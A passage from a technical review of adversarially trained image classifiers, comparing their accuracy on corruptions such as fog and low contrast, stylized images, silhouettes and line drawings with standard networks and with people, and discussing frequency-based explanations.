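The model-vs-human benchmark uses its own set of distortions and includes human scores, which ImageNet-C lacks. Gavrikov and colleagues report these results for a standard ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

| Distortion | Standard | Robust | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 66.1% |
| Uniform noise | 38.0% | 26.1% | 55.4% |
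| Rotation | 73.9% | 63.8% | 84.5% |
| Power equalisation | 70.7% | 63.6% | 75.9% |
| Low-pass filtering | 39.0% | 40.3% | 56.1% |
| Phase noise | 49.1% | 53.8% | 55.1% |
| Eidolon I | 49.1% | 66.1% | 60.8% |
| Eidolon II | 52.7% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| Eidolon III | 51.0% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

The contrast row is the most striking. The standard network recognised low-contrast images 18 points better than people, but after adversarial training it was 34 points worse. The XCiT-S12 transformer showed the same reversal, falling from 98.9% to 47.6%.

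On the eidolon images, by contrast, the robust network's performance rose to near or above human level. The eidolon manipulations warp and scramble local detail but leave larger forms roughly in place. Glass blur also displaces detail over short distances, and all three of Chen and colleagues' networks gained 20 points or more on it.

This helps explain why low-pass accuracy barely changes. An eidolon image contains false detail, which can mislead a network that relies on detail and does less harm to one that ignores it, whereas a low-pass filter only removes detail. Losing detail should hurt the robust network less, but its lower overall accuracy roughly cancels that advantage, and standard ImageNet networks already rely heavily on low frequencies. Defocus blur, the corruption in the ImageNet-C table most like a low-pass filter, gives an even less favourable result for ResNet-50.

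The uniform-noise result is harder to interpret, because the pictures may have been faint as well as noisy. In its noise experiment, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) first reduced every picture to 30% contrast, which leaves room to add noise without pushing many pixels past black or white. If the benchmark's noise images went through the same step, some of the robust network's 12-point loss on them is due to the low contrast. The 2017 set includes a condition with pictures at 30% contrast and no noise. A robust network's score on that condition would show how much of the failure is not caused by noise.

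### Does the corruption's frequency explain the failures?

Yin and colleagues proposed that adversarial training trades one end of the spectrum for the other. A robust network relies on low frequencies, so it should resist corruptions that change mostly high frequencies and suffer from those that change mostly low ones. To classify a corruption C, they subtracted the original picture X from the corrupted one and measured what share of the difference was at high frequencies:

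$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

Here H is a high-pass filter. Noise scores high on this measure, while fog and contrast score low. The robust network's gain over the standard one generally increased with the score across the CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

The best support for the idea comes from networks that had no adversarial training. Yin and colleagues put a fixed filter in front of a ResNet-50 and tested the network on ImageNet-C corruptions.

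| Test pictures | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% |

Forcing a network to use low frequencies made it worse on fog and contrast corruptions and better on noise, while forcing it to use high frequencies did the reverse. A shift toward low frequencies is therefore enough to produce the robust networks' pattern of failures, though the losses here were much smaller than those Chen and colleagues saw.

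Chan and colleagues tried a similar intervention during adversarial training. They reversed their frequency penalty so that it pushed a network trained with one-step attacks toward high frequencies. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.2% on fog and from 44.1% to 50.9% on contrast, and fell from 69.4% to 62.9% on Gaussian noise. All three changes are in the predicted direction, but accuracy varied by about as much between repeated runs.

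The same paper also has evidence against the frequency account. Chan and colleagues ranked 19 corruptions by how strongly they favour low frequencies. The top four were fog, saturation, contrast and brightness, with similar scores, so if the frequency account is right, a robust network should do badly on all four.

| CIFAR-10 test pictures | Standard | PGD-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.1% | 79.3% | −13.8 |
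| Saturation | 89.3% | 76.3% | −13.0 |
| Brightness | 91.6% | 76.0% | −15.6 |
| Fog | 86.2% | 56.4% | −29.9 |
| Contrast | 75.1% | 41.2% | −33.9 |

The robust network lost about as much accuracy on pictures with altered saturation or brightness as it did on clean pictures, and more than twice as much on pictures with fog or altered contrast. Saturation and fog were similarly difficult for the standard network, which scored within about three points on the two, but the robust network scored 20 points lower on fog than on saturation. Low frequency alone therefore can't explain why fog is hard for the robust network.

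### The fog-noise experiment

Yin and colleagues also ran a test that contradicted their own explanation. If fog is hard because it disturbs low frequencies, training on other disturbances at those frequencies should help. They measured how strongly fog changes pictures at each frequency, then made random noise with the same average strength at each one, which they called fog noise. Training a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with this noise added did not help it on fog.

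| Fog strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The training made the network worse on fog at every strength, by 28 points at the strongest. The network became more resistant to noise at single low frequencies, but that resistance didn't carry over to fog.

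The suggested reason is that a network can't ignore low frequencies as easily as high ones. Low-frequency noise shares frequencies with the information the network needs, so learning to ignore the noise may mean ignoring some of that information too.

A second problem with the comparison is that fog noise matches fog only in how strong the change is at each frequency. The noise is random and unrelated to the underlying image, whereas real fog also fades whatever is behind it.

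### Spectral mismatch

Gavrikov and colleagues argue instead that training on more images with the frequency spectrum of ordinary photographs could make a network worse on images with a different spectrum. Adversarial training images have almost the same spectrum as ordinary photographs because the perturbations are small. On the benchmark, robust networks did lose accuracy on several distortions with unusual spectra, including contrast, uniform noise and high-pass filtering. They often gained accuracy on the eidolon images, whose spectra are close to normal.

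However, standard training also uses images with an ordinary frequency spectrum. Both networks therefore face the same mismatch at test time, and the account doesn't explain why the adversarially trained one should handle it worse.

The size of the loss also doesn't closely track how abnormal the spectrum is. High-pass images have an extremely abnormal spectrum, but the robust ResNet-50 lost only 7 points on them, compared with 51 on contrast. It gained almost 5 on phase noise, which Gavrikov and colleagues list among the distortions with unusual spectra. They note that the losses seem largest when the mismatch is at the lowest frequencies, as it is for contrast, which brings their explanation closer to Yin and colleagues'.

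### Ignoring weak signals

A third possibility is that robust networks are insensitive to anything faint, whatever its frequency. A network that has learned to ignore slight changes can also ignore small differences that matter, which researchers call excessive invariance. The network still responds to the important contours in an ordinary photograph because they are strong, but fog and low contrast make them as faint as the perturbations it has learned to ignore.

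This explanation suits contrast particularly well. Reducing the contrast of a picture X to a fraction c pulls every pixel toward the average brightness m:

$$C(X) = m + c\,(X-m), \qquad C(X)-X = -(1-c)(X-m)$$

Lowering an image's contrast reduces the amplitude of every frequency component except the constant average by the same proportion, and leaves their positions unchanged. It counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so most of the change occurs there too. The useful signal would weaken by the same proportion for a network that used only high frequencies as for one that used only low frequencies.

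If the pixel values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph typically differ from the average by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the whole pattern has an ℓ2 norm of about 97. Reducing the contrast to 3% of the original lowers the norm to about 2.9, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 could erase the picture completely and leave a flat grey square. The differences that separate one class from another are only part of the pattern, so the attacker could erase them even at higher contrasts.

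Reducing contrast alone wouldn't change the answer of a linear classifier that ignored average brightness and had no fixed offset, because all its evidence would shrink by the same factor. So something in the network must treat weak signals differently from strong ones, as a threshold would.

Suppose a channel outputs max(0, s − t), where s is the strength of a contour and t is a threshold. An attack can raise s by up to 0.3.

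| | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong contour (s = 1) | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| No contour, under attack (s = 0.3) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Strong contour at 30% contrast (s = 0.3) | 0.2 | 0 |

Raising the threshold blocks the false contour and still lets the strong one through. But it also blocks the strong contour when its contrast drops to 30%, because the channel's response is then indistinguishable from its response to an attack. None of these studies measured thresholds inside robust networks, so this example shows only how such a failure could arise.

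The account explains why changes to brightness and saturation, which mostly leave contours strong, do little harm, and why fog noise is a poor substitute for fog. It also fits a result from Yin and colleagues, who trained a network on Gaussian noise instead of attacks. Such training also teaches a network to ignore small variations, and accuracy on contrast-corrupted images fell from 82.3% to 57.0%.

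This explanation fits the high-pass filter result less well. Removing the strongest part of a picture should weaken the network's signals, yet the filter improved accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images. For fog, at least, the frequency of the haze probably matters in its own right, because the filter can remove some of it. The two explanations also overlap, since faint detail in photographs is mostly high-frequency. Reducing the contrast of only the low frequencies, and then of only the high ones, would help tell the explanations apart.

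### Would a smaller budget avoid the problem?

Most of these results come from networks trained to resist fairly large attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argue that adversarial training got its bad reputation on corruptions because researchers used publicly available robust models without adjusting the attack budget. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below the standard network's 74.5%, but with a budget of 1/255 it was 82.7%.

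Their ℓ2 results show what happens to individual corruptions:

| ℓ2 budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
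| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

Average accuracy on corrupted images was highest with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, which lets an attacker change every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about half a brightness step. Accuracy on clean images at that budget was 93.6%, 1.5 points below standard training. Kireev and colleagues chose the budget using the same corruptions on which they reported results, which could inflate the result, but they got the same budget when they used four separate corruptions.

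Such small attacks are surprisingly helpful, given that the corruptions are about ten times as large in ℓ2 norm. Kireev and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random noise. In an image with many pixels, noise of a fixed strength almost always lands at nearly the same distance from the original, so the network trains only around that distance. One network trained this way had a higher loss on images with less noise than it had seen in training. Adversarial training avoids this kind of overfitting because its perturbations can be any size up to the limit. Mixing clean images into the noise training also fixed the problem and raised accuracy on corruptions from 80.5% to 85.0%, although part of that gain comes from testing on noise the network had trained on.

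The reply holds for the average but not for fog or contrast. Accuracy on both fell from the smallest budget onward. At the best overall budget, it had dropped 11 points on fog and 13 on contrast, but less than two on clean images and on brightness. This difference is also the clearest sign that lower general accuracy doesn't cause the failures. Both the frequency account and the weak-signal account would predict a steady decline.

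The gain also doesn't carry over well to larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training with the best ℓ2 budget raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. The improvement was confined to the more severe corruptions. The robust network was slightly worse than the standard one at the mildest level (70.1% against 70.9%) and slightly better at the strongest (27.9% against 25.4%).

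Other methods do better on corruptions. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of image transformations, reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 52.3% on the ImageNet subset, with negligible loss of clean accuracy. Kireev and colleagues raised these figures to 88.5% and 54.8% by combining AugMix with a version of adversarial training that perturbs a network's internal responses as well as its input. Adversarial training may therefore be more useful against corruptions when combined with other training than when used alone.

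AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, largely avoided the fog problem. It trains on clean and adversarial pictures together but normalises the network's responses to each kind separately. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, it scored 88.2% on fog, about the same as standard training, and 82.9% on average, though it still lost 8 points on contrast.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some newer work on robust models does not examine each corruption separately. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compared several adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C. Its method had the highest average accuracy, 0.57 points above plain adversarial training. With an average gain that small, the method could easily still have the usual failures on fog and contrast.

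*From Snow to Rain* (2026) includes a method that searches for the most damaging version of a weather effect such as snow, rather than small pixel changes, and trains the network on the result. Networks trained on weather effects, with or without this search, were much more accurate under heavy snow than those trained with AugMix, whose accuracy fell to about 55% at the strongest level. Training on severe snow gave 2 to 3 points higher accuracy under heavy snow than training on mild snow, but mild training gave better-calibrated confidence when the snow was light.

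Training for a known corruption is a promising way to handle it, but this differs from human robustness because the training is designed with the test in mind. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018) found that networks trained directly on a distortion consistently beat people on that distortion but generalised very poorly to others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise did not make a network robust to uniform noise. People did better than the standard networks on nearly all of the study's 12 distortions.

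## Why do they still fail on stylized images, silhouettes and line drawings?

Adversarial training usually makes a network better at recognising stylized images and silhouettes, hardly changes its score on edge drawings and tends to lower it slightly on sketches. Even the improved scores are mostly low. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classifies about a quarter of edge drawings, while people correctly classify 87%. These networks favour shape over texture when the two conflict, but recognising an object is harder when shape is the only useful cue.

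### Stylized images

Zhang and Zhu rendered the test images of Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, using the method that produced Stylized-ImageNet. They then tested the ResNet-18 networks from their shuffling experiment on these stylized images. Each network's score again covers only the images it had classified correctly in their original form.

| Network | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, stylized | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, stylized |
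|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Underfitted | 69.0% | 9.8% | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 69.4% | 18.3% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 54.4% | 18.8% |
| Robust, ℓ2 4 | 74.1% | 22.5% | 64.2% | 21.1% |
| Robust, ℓ2 8 | 69.8% | 21.6% | 58.2% | 20.4% |

Every robust network beat the standard one on both datasets. Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain this advantage. The underfitted network was about as accurate on clean Caltech-256 pictures as the robust network with an ℓ2 budget of 8, but it recognised less than half as many after stylization. Still, the best robust network failed on more than three quarters of the Caltech-256 pictures it had recognised before stylization.

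The Caltech-256 gain also shrinks if we include the pictures that each network missed in their original form. The standard network recognised 14.0% of the whole test set in both forms (16.8% of 83.3%), compared with 16.7% for the best robust network and 13.1% for the network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet the improvement is larger, from 5.2% to 13.5%.

Chen and colleagues stylized ImageNet photographs that both the standard and the robust version of an architecture had classified correctly. They also made a set of black-and-white pictures and a set of silhouettes, both with little or no texture. Each cell shows the standard network's accuracy, then the robust network's.

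| Pictures | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Black-and-white | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |

According to the paper, robust networks did better on all three sets, but GoogLeNet got slightly worse on stylized photographs. That drop was measured on about 20,000 pictures, so it is unlikely to be sampling error, although a second training run might reverse it.

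Stylized photographs still contain plenty of usable information, since a network can classify them far better if it trains on them. In Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 study, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had the correct label among its top five predictions for 16.4% of stylized photographs, compared with 79.0% for one trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

The same team's BagNets show that some of this information is local. A BagNet limited to regions 33 pixels wide reached 48.9% accuracy after training on stylized photographs, and one limited to 9 pixels reached 10.0%. A robust network's modest gain on stylized images could therefore come from using contour fragments better, without any improvement in recognizing the object's overall shape.

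### Saturated and black-and-white pictures

The gains are much larger when a picture loses its shading but keeps its contours in place. Zhang and Zhu tested this with what they call saturation, which pushes pixel values toward 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with vivid colour. A value v between 0 and 1 becomes

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

where p is the saturation level. Level 2 leaves the picture unchanged, higher levels push values toward the extremes, and lower levels pull them toward mid-grey. For example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.52 at level 1, 0.83 at level 8 and 0.998 at level 1,024. These are some of the results on Caltech-256, again counting only pictures that each network had classified correctly before the change:

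| Network | Level 0.25 | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 64 | Level 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.6% | 85.2% | 90.1% | 65.4% | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| Underfitted | 31.8% | 91.0% | 84.5% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 23.1% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 32.7% | 89.4% | 90.2% | 69.1% | 38.0% | 34.8% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 32.8% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 70.3% | 53.8% | 51.9% |

At the strongest saturation level, the standard network still classified a fifth of its pictures correctly, and the most heavily trained robust network half. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard network scored 1.9% and the robust network 34.0%. On CIFAR-10, they scored 31.1% and 64.6%. Training with larger ℓ∞ budgets steadily raised accuracy on the most saturated Caltech-256 pictures but slightly lowered it on stylized Caltech-256.

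Converting images to black and white does nearly the same thing as raising saturation to its highest level, and adversarial training helps by a similar amount. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on black-and-white pictures from 17.0% to 53.9%, while ResNet-18's accuracy at the highest saturation level rose from 20.0% to 51.9%. GoogLeNet gained only one point on black-and-white pictures, mainly because its standard version already scored 43.5%. The size of the gain therefore depends a lot on how badly the standard network does.

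Both teams treat these results as evidence that robust networks rely on shape. However, the conversion to black and white removes only texture that is entirely lighter or entirely darker than mid-grey. Differences that cross mid-grey, such as a zebra's stripes, become full-contrast edges. The results show that robust networks handle bold light and dark regions well, including coarse markings as well as object outlines.

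The results at low saturation levels fit that reading. Robust networks' accuracy collapses when an image's contrast is reduced evenly, but at saturation level 0.25 they did slightly better than the standard network. That level flattens the middle tones but leaves pure black and white unchanged, so the strongest contours may have survived.

### How far behind people are they?

The model-vs-human benchmark includes human scores for four sets of pictures with missing or altered texture. Geirhos and colleagues made the edge drawings and silhouettes from the 160 object photographs they also used for their cue-conflict images. For the edge drawings, a program blurred each photograph slightly and drew thin black lines wherever brightness changed sharply. For the silhouettes, the team filled each object in black and corrected the results by hand, because a program can't determine which enclosed areas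 should be solid, such as a car's wheel but not a doughnut's hole. The 800 sketches and 800 stylized photographs come from two larger ImageNet-based collections.

Gavrikov and colleagues report these scores for ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

| Pictures | Standard | Robust, ℓ2 | Robust, ℓ∞ | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 87.1% |
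| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 58.8% | 75.3% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% | 91.6% |
| Stylized photographs | 34.4% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 47.1% |

With ℓ2 adversarial training, the network recognised 20 more of the 160 silhouettes, which closed nearly half of the gap with people. On edge drawings it recognised 41 instead of 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it was still more than 60 percentage points behind people.

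Results for the other two ResNets were mixed. ResNet-18 gained 19 points on silhouettes and 9 on edge drawings with the same ℓ2 budget, but lost 8 on sketches. WideResNet-50-2 gained only 3 points on silhouettes, lost 4 on sketches and hardly changed on edge drawings. All three ResNets did better on stylized photographs.

Adversarially trained versions of WideResNet-50-2 were 6 to 10 points more accurate than the standard version on stylized photographs. Gavrikov and colleagues write that only cue-conflict images clearly benefit from adversarial training in this network, but they base this on a comparison between training budgets that doesn't include the standard version.

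### Why the human lead on stylized images is small

The robust ResNet-50 is only about five points behind people on stylized photographs, mainly because people do badly on them too. Five people each classified 800 of these pictures. The original benchmark paper also supports a low human score. Geirhos and colleagues list stylized images among the 12 sets on which models exceeded human accuracy, and edge drawings, silhouettes and sketches among the five on which people were better. The small gap on stylized photographs is therefore weak evidence that the model recognizes shapes as people do.

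The human score of 47.1% is also not comparable with the 15.6% that Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 scored on stylized photographs. The benchmark offers 16 answers, so guessing succeeds 6% of the time. Chen and colleagues' network had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, many of which are hard to tell apart even in ordinary photographs.

Such choices can greatly change scores on silhouettes. The standard ResNet-50 scored 48.1% on the benchmark's silhouettes but 4.0% on Chen and colleagues', and the robust one scored 60.6% and 22.3%. Chen and colleagues accepted any label within the correct everyday class, so "sandpiper" would count for any bird. But only 227 of ImageNet's labels belong to the 16 classes, and choosing any of the other 773 counted as an error. A label chosen at random would be right about 1.4% of the time.

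Chen and colleagues' silhouettes were also harder to recognise than the benchmark's. Chen and colleagues used a segmentation network to find objects in ordinary photographs, where an object may be partly hidden or cut off by the frame. Unlike Geirhos and colleagues, who made the benchmark, they did not report correcting the outlines by hand. The benchmark's objects stand alone on white, and Geirhos and colleagues kept only photographs that four standard networks classified correctly. That selection may also slightly favour standard networks, because a robust network might have misclassified some of the original photographs.

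### A transformer that got worse

In Gavrikov and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised the transformer XCiT-S12's shape accuracy on cue-conflict images by 21 points but lowered its accuracy on stylized photographs from 57.8% to 48.8%. Its accuracy on edge drawings fell from 37.5% to 31.9%, while its accuracy on silhouettes and sketches changed by less than two points. Their frequency-based explanation does not account for the drop on stylized photographs.

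The training recipe may be part of the reason. The standard and robust transformers came from different sources, whereas the two models in each ResNet pair shared a source. In the 2021 benchmark study, Geirhos and colleagues found that random changes to the training pictures, such as crops and colour shifts, explained why one family of networks was unusually good with noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. A difference in such settings could also affect XCiT's score on stylized photographs. Training both versions with the same settings would show how much of the nine-point loss comes from adversarial training.

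The robust XCiT-S12 was still more accurate on stylized photographs than any of the robust ResNets, and slightly more accurate than people. Larger robust versions reached 52.6% and 54.1%. Under the benchmark's conditions, these transformers are at least as accurate as people on stylized images, so they fail only in comparison with the standard network.

### Style transfer changes colour and contours

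Stylized images are an imperfect test of shape because style transfer changes more than texture. It also replaces the colours, breaks up or bends the outlines, and can add strong brushwork to a plain background. Zhang and Zhu concede that nobody can fully separate texture, shape and other information in a picture.

Other sets in the benchmark test colour separately. Gavrikov and colleagues' ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3 recognised 92.8% of greyscale pictures and 90.7% of pictures with false colours, both above the human scores of about 89%. So unusual colour alone can't explain a score of 42% on stylized photographs.

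Damage to contours is a more plausible cause, but none of these experiments isolates it. The low human score suggests that the damage is often serious, but a network trained on stylized photographs classifies them well, so the outlines must be recoverable in most pictures. Drawing each object's original outline over its stylized version would test this directly. If damaged contours are the main problem, accuracy should rise sharply.

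### Thin lines have little low-frequency energy

Another possible reason for the failure on line drawings is that a robust network depends on low frequencies, which thin lines mostly lack. Suppose an object covers half the width of a 224-pixel image. In a silhouette, a row across the object has 112 black pixels and 112 white ones, and frequencies up to 11 cycles per image width contain about 97% of the variation in brightness. In an outline drawing, the same row has only two black pixels, one at each side of the object. The same low frequencies contain only 9% of the variation, and a low-pass filter with that cutoff would fade the lines to about a tenth of their contrast.

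This fits the larger gains on silhouettes than on edge drawings, and also a filtering test that Zhang and Zhu ran on Caltech-256. After high-pass filtering, an ℓ∞-trained network still recognised only 3.6% of the pictures it had recognised before, compared with 16.5% for the standard network. After low-pass filtering, the robust network still recognised 71.1%, compared with 15.8% for the standard network. That advantage is far larger than robust ImageNet networks have shown on low-pass pictures.

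Low-frequency reliance can't be the main reason for failure on edge drawings, because standard networks make more use of high frequencies and fail about as badly. If adversarial training had made thin lines much harder to use, the robust ResNet-50 should have done worse than the standard one, but it did slightly better. These results also count against Gavrikov and colleagues' idea that robust networks lose accuracy on pictures with unusual frequency spectra. Edge drawings have far more high-frequency energy than photographs, yet the ResNets lost little or no accuracy on them after adversarial training.

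The edge drawings have black lines on white, while the high-pass photographs have lower contrast, with faint lines on grey. A robust network might respond to the black lines but ignore the faint ones. Redrawing the same outlines at several thicknesses and contrasts would separate the effects of thickness and contrast, but nobody appears to have tried this with robust networks.

### A preference for shape without the ability to identify it

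Researchers have tested the third explanation directly by removing texture and having the network classify the object, and the results support it. Adversarial training roughly tripled ResNet-50's shape bias, but the network correctly classified only three more of the 160 edge drawings and slightly fewer sketches. After adversarial training, XCiT-S12 classified cue-conflict images by shape much more often but became worse at edge drawings. The silhouette results show some real improvement in recognising shape, but it is much smaller than the increase in shape bias.

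Similarly, the saliency maps of Zhang and Zhu's robust networks followed object contours even on stylized pictures, but the networks misclassified about four fifths of those pictures. A network can therefore respond to an object's outline without classifying the object correctly.

The edge drawings and silhouettes make an especially informative comparison because they show the same objects. An edge drawing usually has most of the outer contour plus the contours inside it, so it should contain more information about shape than a silhouette. People used this information, scoring 12 points higher on the edge drawings than on the silhouettes, but the robust ResNet-50 scored 35 points lower. The network can therefore use shape only when it appears in a suitable form, and a dark region on white evidently works better than lines.

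Much of this failure probably comes from unfamiliarity with such pictures, a problem that Geirhos and colleagues raised in 2018. Adversarial training does little to help, because its perturbed pictures still look like photographs and the network never sees a labelled line drawing. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet was 16.4% without training on stylized images and 79.0% with it, which shows how much such experience can matter for stylized pictures. A similar experiment for line drawings would add some to adversarial training, then test the network on drawings in a different style, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning one way of drawing.

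## How closely do their cues and errors match those of people?

Adversarially trained models look less like people on stricter tests than shape bias. Adversarial training closes about two thirds of the gap in shape bias between a standard ResNet-50 and people, but only about a quarter of the gap in error consistency. It also seems to make networks more vulnerable to noise at frequencies where noise hardly affects people. On pictures designed to make robust models disagree, none of the four models tested predicted people's choices better than a coin toss. But other experiments show that robust models and people both use some cues that standard models make little use of.

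### Which frequencies do people need?

Critical band masking finds the spatial frequencies that matter for recognition by covering them with noise, one band at a time. If a little noise in a band makes a picture unrecognisable, the observer depends on that band. If heavy noise there does no harm, the observer can manage without it. Hearing researchers devised the method, and vision researchers later used it to study how people recognise letters. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied it to photographs, with 14 people and 76 networks:

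1. Take an ImageNet photograph from one of 16 everyday classes, convert it to grey and reduce its contrast to 20%, which leaves room to add strong noise.
2. Add random noise limited to a band one octave wide. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 20 to 40 cycles per image. The seven bands have centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles, and the noise has four strengths, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1.
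3. Ask the observer to name the object's class.
4. For each band, find the noise strength that brings accuracy down to 50%.
5. Convert each threshold to a sensitivity score: 4 for a threshold of 0.02, 3 for 0.04, 2 for 0.08, 1 for 0.16, and 0 if even the strongest noise leaves accuracy above 50%.
6. Fit a bell-shaped curve to the seven scores.

The fitted curve is the observer's frequency channel:

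$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad \text{bandwidth} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4} \approx 2.35\,\sigma, \qquad \text{centre} = 1.75 \times 2^{\mu}$$

Here x is the number of octaves above 1.75 cycles, A is the height of the curve, and the bandwidth is its width at half that height, in octaves.

People's channel, the band of spatial frequencies they use to recognise objects, was 1.00 octave wide and centred at 39.6 cycles per image. This was surprising because photographs contain objects and features of many sizes, yet people seem to recognise them through a band about as narrow as the one they use for letters and simple gratings. The networks' channels were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide. Subramanian and colleagues describe these as two to four times as wide as the human channel, though the widest is almost six times as wide. The networks therefore fail to recognise objects when noise is added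 at high and low frequencies where people tolerate it.

People's channel is clearly narrower than the networks' on any of these figures, but its exact width is uncertain. The fitted human curve is well above zero in only two of the seven bands, and each band is an octave wide. Fitting a curve to each person separately gave an average width of 1.43 octaves instead of 1.00. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 14 people's answers with a different definition of bandwidth and got 1.5 octaves, compared with about four for networks.

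Its position is less settled. The 2026 analysis puts the centre close to 19 cycles per image, about an octave lower than before. The lower figure fits better with the blur that best aligned OpenCLIP's errors with people's, which keeps about 41% of a grating's amplitude at 19 cycles but only 2% at 39.6. (People in that benchmark saw each picture for 200 ms, whereas here they had unlimited time, so the two experiments may not have measured quite the same channel.)

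### Adversarial training and the width of the channel

Subramanian and colleagues report that the channel widens as the perturbation budget grows, which takes networks further from people. Applying their formulas to the fitted curves in their supplement gives these values for ResNet-50 networks trained with an ℓ2 budget:

| Observer | Centre (cycles per image) | Bandwidth (octaves) |
|---|---|---|
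| Budget 0 | 33 | 4.5 |
| Budget 0.01 | 39 | 4.6 |
| Budget 0.03 | 28 | 3.9 |
| Budget 0.05 | 28 | 3.9 |
| Budget 0.1 | 34 | 4.9 |
| Budget 0.25 | 30 | 6.4 |
| People | 40 | 1.0 |

The channel doesn't widen steadily across the smallest budgets, probably in part because of noise. Another standard ResNet-50 in the study had a bandwidth of 4.0 octaves, half an octave less than the control with a budget of 0. Each combination of band and noise strength was tested on only about 31 pictures, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

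The paper is also inconsistent about the strongest robust models. In its main text, the network with a budget of 1 has the widest channel, at 5.98 octaves, but the supplement implies a width of 6.4 octaves for a budget of 0.25. The supplement also lists the networks with budgets of 1, 3 and 5 among those the team could not test, because they scored below 50% on the grey, low-contrast pictures even without noise. If the supplement is right, the networks that look most humanlike on cue-conflict images have no measured channel, and the evidence for widening comes only from budgets of 0.5 or less, at which ResNet-50's shape bias is still below 45%.

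Low accuracy could also make a channel look wider than it is. A little noise at any frequency is enough to lower a network's accuracy from 55% to 50%, but lowering it from 90% to 50% takes much more. Subramanian and colleagues also measured the noise needed to halve each network's starting accuracy. They report very similar channels with this measure, which makes this explanation less likely, but they checked only a fraction of the networks.

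### How can a wider channel go with low-frequency reliance?

A wider channel is compatible with greater reliance on low frequencies if the channel widens mostly at the low end, as the fitted curves suggest it does. The lower edge of the channel, where the curve reaches half its height, is at about 7 cycles per image in the network with a budget of 0 and about 3 in the network with a budget of 0.25. In both networks, the upper edge is beyond the 112-cycle limit for vertical or horizontal stripes, so the channel had little room to widen upwards.

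The thresholds implied by the curves change in the same way. At 3.5 cycles, the noise needed to reduce accuracy to 50% falls from about 0.16 to 0.075. At 112 cycles, it falls only from 0.044 to 0.036. So this robust network became much more sensitive to low-frequency noise and slightly more sensitive to high-frequency noise.

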